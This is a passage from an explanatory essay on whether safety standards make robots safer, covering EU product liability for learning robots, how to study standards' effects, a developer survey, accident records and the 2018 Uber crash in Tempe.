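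The woman doesn't have to explain the neural network. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. The manufacturer may rebut these presumptions, but it would need good records of what the robot had learned and when.

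Time limits suit learning robots less well. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market. A substantial modification starts a new period, but gradual learning may never count as one. If a robot sold in January 2027 learned a dangerous behavior in February 2037, the people it hurt would have to rely on other national laws, such as those on negligence.

### Is following a standard a defence?

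Following a safety standard generally isn't a defence against liability. The closest defence in the product liability directive is for manufacturers who can prove that complying with legal requirements caused the defect itself. If a law required every robot to sound a loud chime at corners, and the chime startled a patient into falling, the manufacturer could use this defence. BS 8611 and the ISO standards are voluntary, so following them doesn't count as complying with a legal requirement. Even a binding rule would help only if it had forced the manufacturer to build the robot in the harmful way.

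If the woman shows that the robot violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court presumes that the robot was defective. Ignoring a voluntary standard doesn't trigger this presumption, though her lawyer would probably ask why the manufacturer hadn't done what its competitors did. A manufacturer that followed the standard can offer this as evidence that its robot was as safe as people could expect, but the court may disagree, particularly if the standard didn't mention crutches.

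Standards can also weaken the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, when it sold the robot or while it kept control, made discovery impossible. This defence is a legal version of Matthias's argument, and manufacturers of learning robots are likely to try it. But it depends on what anyone could have known, so a manufacturer's own ignorance isn't enough. Once a published standard describes a hazard and how to test for it, the manufacturer can hardly claim that nobody could have discovered it.

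It is less clear how a court would treat a manufacturer that knew its robot would learn something new but couldn't have known what. The directive lets member states keep existing laws that exclude this defence, and introduce new ones for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it. The woman on crutches could therefore receive compensation in one country and nothing under the directive in another, even if the robot and the accident were the same.

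## Whether standards reduce errors in practice

A court can compensate the woman on crutches without deciding whether a better standard would have protected her. But a hospital that pays more for robots built to a standard needs to know whether standards reduce errors, because it could spend the money on wider corridors or more porters instead. Very little evidence bears directly on this question, and some of the apparent evidence doesn't show whether standards work.

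### What would have to be shown

A standard works only if it makes robots fail less often or less badly. Finding that robots built to the standard are safer than others isn't enough to show this, since something else might explain both why they meet the standard and why they are safer. Graydon and Holloway (2015), in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, suggest developers' care and attention as one such explanation.

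Suppose 40 companies make delivery robots. Robots from the 20 careful companies injure six people a year in each hospital, and robots from the 20 careless ones injure 18. Following the standard changes neither figure, but careful companies are more likely to follow it.

| | Companies that follow the standard | Companies that don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful (6 injuries) | 16 | 4 |
| Careless (18 injuries) | 4 | 16 |
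| Average injuries per hospital | 8.4 | 15.6 |

Robots built to the standard cause 46 per cent fewer injuries than other robots, but the standard itself has prevented no injuries. The difference arises because careful companies are more likely to adopt the standard. Comparing careful companies that follow it with careful companies that don't would remove this bias, but nobody publishes information on which companies are careless.

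Researchers could instead compare a company's robots before and after it adopts the standard. But the newer robots will probably also have better cameras, and companies often change their methods after a bad year. A hospital that averages 12 injuries a year and has just had 20 will probably have fewer the next year whatever it does.

A standard can also change what people record. Suppose a robot makes 1,460 close passes a year and staff report one in 20, or 73. The manufacturer then adopts a standard that requires automatic logs. Close passes fall to 1,000, but the logs capture 80 per cent of them, so the recorded number rises to 800. The robot now appears about eleven times as dangerous, even though it makes fewer close passes.

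Deaths are harder to miss, but they are too rare for most comparisons. If robots killed one patient a year in every hundred hospitals and a standard halved that rate, researchers would have to follow about 4,700 hospitals with the standard and 4,700 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Rushby (2014) argues that researchers can't expect to evaluate standards for safety-critical software by counting faults or failures, because good software should show none. He proposes treating compliance as a reason for confidence that a program has no faults, and using that confidence to predict its future behaviour. If assessors are right 95 per cent of the time when they conclude that a robot's stop program has no dangerous faults, the chance that the program never fails dangerously is at least 95 per cent, however long the robot works. Researchers could test the assessors'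 judgement by searching for faults in programs that had passed, but they would need some way to find faults that the assessors had missed.

### Planning the experiment

Graydon and Holloway, who work at NASA, wrote their paper after a May 2014 workshop on software safety standards. They argue that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment, in which developers build a system and find out later whether it is safe. If nobody collects suitable data, the experiment is also unplanned, and developers will probably learn little from it.

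Researchers planning a study of whether a standard works first need to decide what "works" means, because that determines what they should count. According to Graydon and Holloway, a standard might limit the uncertainty about whether a system is safe, prevent particular mistakes, teach developers good practice, deter incompetent developers, or give certifiers a reason to refuse a bad design. If BS 8611 works by reminding developers of people who can't move out of a robot's way, researchers should count omissions in specifications. If a standard works by giving certifiers grounds to refuse a design, they should count the design changes that certifiers obtained, and the standard's wording may hardly matter.

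Many software standards also aim at correctness, meaning that the program does what its specification says. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, leaves safety analysis to other documents. A robot with a correct program can still hurt people, so a standard might reduce programming mistakes without reducing injuries, and whether a study found a benefit could depend on which of the two it counted.

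Researchers must also choose between studying the text of a standard, the way companies apply it, and the "recipe" of techniques a company uses to comply. The text is easy to obtain, but two companies may interpret it differently. Studying actual use accounts for those differences, but companies may refuse to release their bug reports in case competitors or lawyers use them. Results for a recipe can apply to any standard that permits it, but may mislead if developers work more carefully when they expect an outside audit.

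Graydon and Holloway describe four strategies for the assessment itself. The examples are for the delivery robot.

| Strategy | Possible study | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure the overall effect | Compare injuries from robots built to different standards | Injuries are rare and the hospitals differ |
| Assess each requirement | Test whether listing the people affected helps developers find hazards | Requirements may work only in combination |
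| Test a necessary condition | Ask 20 assessors whether the same robot complies | They could all agree and be wrong |
| Check past problems | See whether a new rule on night tests reduces close passes at night | The rule may cause problems elsewhere |

Some of these studies could use historical records or surveys, but an experiment would give better evidence of whether a standard causes developers to make fewer errors. Suppose 40 developers each write a specification for the hospital robot, and a random half of them use BS 8611. Suppose also that 13 of the 20 with the guide specify a minimum distance from people, compared with five of those without it. If the guide made no difference, a gap this large would appear in only about one experiment in 40. The result would show that the guide helps developers notice one omission during an exercise. It wouldn't show that they would keep the requirement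 in a real project with a deadline, or that fewer patients would get hurt.

Professional developers are hard to recruit for such experiments, and students may not be a good substitute. Graydon and Holloway suggest that employers let staff volunteer as participants, much as they let staff review technical papers. They also suggest that a trusted broker collect companies' defect records and remove identifying details. They ask standards committees to define what it would mean for their standards to work.

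### The evidence behind IEEE 7009

The drafting group for IEEE 7009, the fail-safe standard, has published a list of the research it collected. The list has 505 entries, sorted into categories adapted from evidence-based medicine: 365 syntheses of other research, 44 standards, 20 synopses and six operational systems. The other 70, or 14 per cent, are empirical studies.

None of the seventy studies can have measured whether the published standard reduces failures. The standard came out in July 2024 and the *7009X Evidence Base* (2024) followed on 10 August, too soon for anyone to have designed a robot to the standard, put it to work and studied its failures.

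The studies might still justify individual requirements. An experiment on robots and glass doors could be a good reason to require a bumper that cuts the motors. Readers can't easily check this, because each entry gives a title, a year, a link and some details about the list's versions, but not the requirement that the source supports. Wallace warns that a source's inclusion doesn't imply that it influenced the standard, and tells readers not to confuse correlation with causation. His warning is about whether research shaped the standard's text. The list wasn't meant to show whether that text then changes how robots behave.

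The total is also a poor measure of how much the drafters had read. The list had 322 entries in June 2023, a few months before the ballot on the standard began. Later versions added sources for the follow-on project. They also added older sources, mainly studies, that the group already had but had not listed.

A table that matched each requirement to its evidence would be much more useful than a longer list. The committee behind DO-178C has done a little of this. According to Graydon and Holloway, it published brief reasons for some of the standard's objectives, but no argument for the standard as a whole.

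### What developers say they do

Even a well-supported standard prevents no errors if developers ignore it. The survey by Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues is one of the few to ask developers about autonomous systems. It came out in 2025, but developers answered it between April and June 2019.

The researchers recruited people through their own contacts, mailing lists, conferences and emails to more than 300 people who had written research papers. Of the 129 people who started the questionnaire, 110 had worked on autonomous systems or used a related method of developing software from models. Space was the largest field, with 40 per cent of respondents, and only 9 per cent worked on cars. The questionnaire had 48 questions, and most people had stopped answering by the time it reached standards and testing, near the end.

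| Subject | Number who answered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding standards | 40 | About a quarter followed none |
| Certification | 41 | 24% of systems went through it |
| Checks on safety | 36 | 56% made them |
| Checks on security | 36 | 11% made them |
| Specific checks on autonomous functions | 32 | 56% made them, 22% didn't |
| Specific checks on reused software and other material | 33 | 19% made them, 56% didn't |
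| Bugs specific to autonomous functions | 32 | 28% found some, 47% didn't |

(In the last three rows, the other respondents said that the question didn't apply.)

Of the people who described their system's importance, 45 per cent said that a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, but such a failure may not endanger anybody. Losing a space probe, for example, can be catastrophic for the mission without putting people at risk, and the probe's developers may not need a certificate. The samples are also small. The 24 per cent for certification represents about ten systems, and even if the researchers had chosen the respondents at random, the true share could be between about 12 and 40 per cent.

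The survey also provides little evidence about robots that learn. Only 12 per cent of the autonomous components used machine learning, and most of those had stopped learning before release. That share has probably changed a great deal since 2019, so the survey badly needs repeating, and the researchers are doing so.

None of the survey's research questions compares the bugs of teams that followed standards with those of teams that didn't. Such a comparison could easily mislead, because a team that tests its robot thoroughly will find more bugs than a team that hardly tests it.

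Academic researchers don't use standards much either. In a review of humanoid safety, Sárosi found that few of the 121 studies dealt with standards. Sárosi also cites an earlier review of experiments in which people and robots worked together. More than half of those experiments mentioned no safety standard, and a quarter reported no explicit safety measures. These omissions don't prove that the experiments were dangerous. A researcher may keep a hand on the stop button without mentioning it, and a laboratory prototype doesn't have to meet the requirements for a product.

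The humanoid review covers only work published in English from 2021 to 2025, nearly half of it from the final year, and it doesn't assess the quality of the studies. Companies do much of their safety work in private, so the review can't show how often they use standards. It does show that there is little public evidence on how well standards suit humanoids.

### What accident records can show

Unlike surveys and laboratory tests, accident records describe real injuries. Sárosi mentions a study that sorted 303 reports of accidents involving people and robots into seven patterns, including robots that started unexpectedly and errors in sensors or communication. A committee could use these patterns to check whether its standard covers the ways people actually get hurt.

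The patterns don't show how likely an accident is, because the reports leave out the hours without accidents. The same problem affects counts of workplace deaths. If deaths involving robots rise from four to six a year while the number of robots triples, deaths per robot have halved. Even a falling rate might mean only that more robots work behind fences. To connect the decline with a standard, investigators would have to record which edition of the standard the manufacturer followed and whether the employer later removed a guard.

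Records from robotic surgery are even less suitable for judging autonomous robots, because a surgeon directly controls most of the machines. When a patient dies, the cause may be a broken instrument, the surgeon's decision or the illness. Hospitals also differ in how readily they report problems, so a rise in reports could come from more operations, worse machines or staff reporting more honestly.

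Driverless cars allow a better comparison, because their operators can count both crashes and miles. For human drivers, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, told the US Senate that 36,560 people died on the roads in 2018, and it linked the large majority of those deaths directly to human error.

Suppose a driverless fleet has two injury crashes per million miles and people driving the same streets have five, with the same weather, time of day and reporting rules. This is good evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers, but it doesn't show that any particular standard made it safer. The company may have followed three standards, bought better sensors and kept its cars off the most difficult roads, and the comparison measures only their combined effect. To isolate the effect of one standard, researchers would need a second fleet that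 was similar in every other respect, and no company is likely to build one for them.

Recalls are even more ambiguous. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues mention that Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles because its driver assistance software might cause crashes, but that is the number of cars with the software, not the number of faults. A manufacturer may have no recalls because its products have very few faults or because it isn't looking for them. A stricter standard could therefore increase recalls for a while by making manufacturers look harder.

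### The Uber crash in Tempe

Detailed investigations can show more about the causes of accidents than accident totals can. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the road was dry and lit. Uber's computer was driving, with an operator behind the wheel.

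The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. At 40 miles per hour it would cover about 100 metres in that time, and a car braking hard on a dry road can stop in about 23 metres. But according to the investigators' account in Bus & Motorcoach News, the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Smart Cities Dive reports that it alternated between labelling her a vehicle, a pedestrian and "other", and that Uber hadn't programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

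Each new label also reset the tracking, according to *Blind Spot*, a newsletter's summary of the crash. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 70 centimetres in half a second, so even a short series of positions would have shown that she was crossing the road. A program that discards earlier positions whenever it changes the label can't work out her speed.

The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had disabled its emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically. Volvo's own automatic braking was also off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Uber relied on the operator to take over, but she was looking at her phone, and the system alerted her only about 0.2 seconds before the crash.

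By then the car probably could not have avoided hitting Herzberg, but it could have hit her more slowly. If it had started braking at seven metres per second squared one second before impact, it would have struck her at about 19 miles per hour instead of nearly 40, with roughly a fifth of the energy.

Fortune (2019) reports that the Uber unit had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan. Less than five months before the crash, the unit had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

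| What was missing | Practice that addresses it | Error it might have stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk | Analysis of foreseeable situations, as in ISO 21448 | The wrong prediction of Herzberg's path |
| Tracking that survived a change of label | Tests with a moving dummy that is hard to classify | The repeated loss of her speed and direction |
| Working emergency brakes | A separate, simpler stop function | The failure to brake hard once a crash was imminent |
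| A second operator | A second person, or a camera that checks where the operator is looking | The long glance at the phone |
| A safety plan and a safety division | People with the authority to stop the tests | The removal of several protections at once |

Some of Uber's decisions look reasonable on their own. There was a case for switching off an unreliable emergency brake, because a car that brakes violently for no reason can cause a crash behind it. But that made the operator the last protection, and Uber then removed the colleague who might have noticed that she wasn't watching the road. An assurance case would have listed the operator's attention as an assumption and required Uber to explain how it knew she was watching.

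Uber couldn't have followed ISO 21448, because ISO didn't publish it until 2022. ISO 26262 already required a hazard analysis, but Graydon and Holloway point out that its guidance covers only failures of individual electronic items. The software could overlook a pedestrian outside a crosswalk without any item failing. Addressing the other rows of the table required no new standard, since engineers had long known that a person with nothing to do stops paying attention.

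Even so, we can't tell from the crash how much difference a safety plan makes. Investigators study companies that have had crashes, and companies that haven't may also have lacked a plan and been lucky. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But this is the company's own claim about a situation it already knew. Uber had also made extensive changes after several reviews, so nobody can say which of them mattered most.

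The NTSB also recommended that the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), require safety self-assessments from companies that test developmental driving systems on public roads, as NHTSA (2020) noted in its reply. A self-assessment would have made it harder for Uber to have no plan, but it wouldn't have guaranteed a good one.

### Late, expensive and easy to satisfy on paper

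Critics say standards arrive after the machines they are meant to govern. Novanta, a robot parts supplier involved in developing the safety standard for humanoids, says that standard isn't due until 2028 and that no earlier one exists for humanoids that can fall over. ISO published its standard for personal care robots in 2014 and marked it for revision in July 2021, according to the catalogue entry for ISO (2014). Van der Hoeven reports in *IEEE Report Calls for New Standards to Safely Integrate Humanoid Robots* that an IEEE study group has found existing robot standards inadequate for humanoids.

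The delay matters most for new kinds of failure, such as a two-legged robot that collapses when somebody presses the emergency stop. It matters less for old ones such as memory faults, which can affect humanoids and wheeled robots alike and which standards have covered for years. Sárosi describes an experiment in which researchers fired neutrons at a small AI processor running a learned policy, to imitate years of natural radiation. The error rate was up to 18 times higher than international reliability standards allow. The researchers could recognise this as a serious problem because a limit already existed.

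Committees could write standards faster if they specified less, and Novanta says that the humanoid group does not want to be too prescriptive about software that is changing quickly. But a requirement as flexible as "the robot shall fall safely" would be hard to check, so it seems better to specify the test and leave the method open. For example, the standard could limit the force on a dummy beside the robot and let manufacturers decide whether the robot kneels, sits or leans on a wall.

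The complaint about cost is also partly right. A report for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, says that developing software to the aviation standards is generally expensive, but that the standards have helped to produce systems with excellent operational histories. Graydon and Holloway don't accept a good safety record as proof that a standard works, because the correlation between the two is hard to measure and might be explained by careful developers. Choosing between two standards also requires knowing how much better one works than the other. If the stricter one costs an extra £1.5 million, that is £300,000 per injury prevented if it prevents five more injuries, but £3,000 if it prevents 500 more.

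The accusation of box-ticking is more serious, because a company can produce every required document without making its robot any safer. Graydon and Holloway report that critics think standards focus too much on process and too little on what the software does. They also cite complaints that the Common Criteria, a comparable standard for computer security, has had little visible effect on the number of known vulnerabilities. A company can fill in a table of hazards for the delivery robot in an afternoon by copying most of it from the previous product. An assessor can make this harder by choosing three hazards at random and asking to see the tests, or by walking the robot's route and looking for a hazard that isn't in the table.

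Defenders of standards reply that many errors have known remedies that developers don't use. Farrell and colleagues similarly say that some of the challenges in building reliable autonomous systems can already be tackled with techniques that academics know well but that are not regularly used in practice. A standard can introduce such techniques to a company that has never heard of them. It can also make failures easier to trace by requiring records. Uber's records allowed investigators to reconstruct the Tempe crash to a fraction of a second, but Uber kept them without having a safety plan, so standards aren't the only reason companies keep such records.

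The reply is convincing for particular remedies, such as a separate stop function or a test at night, where engineers can show how each one prevents an error. It is less convincing for a whole standard, which may contain dozens of requirements that nobody has tested. The benefit probably also varies between companies. Several people at the 2014 workshop thought that the best teams would still build safe software without their standards. If so, a standard mainly helps weaker teams, and studies could easily miss its effect.

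Suppose a standard reduces injuries per hospital from 18 to 12 for careless companies' robots, but has no effect on careful companies' robots, which injure six people per hospital. If the two kinds of company are equally common, the average falls from 12 to nine, or by a quarter. But careful companies are more likely to volunteer for a study. If nine in ten volunteers are careful, the average in the study falls only from 7.2 to 6.6, or by 8 per cent, and the researchers may conclude that the standard isn't worth the money.

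A regulator could avoid this by making the standard compulsory in stages, drawing lots to decide which manufacturers must comply in the first year and which in the second. Careless companies would then have to take part and couldn't choose their year. The regulator could also fit the same recorder to every manufacturer's robots before the first year begins. Close passes are frequent enough to show a difference within months, but the regulator would still have to check that fewer close passes meant fewer injuries.
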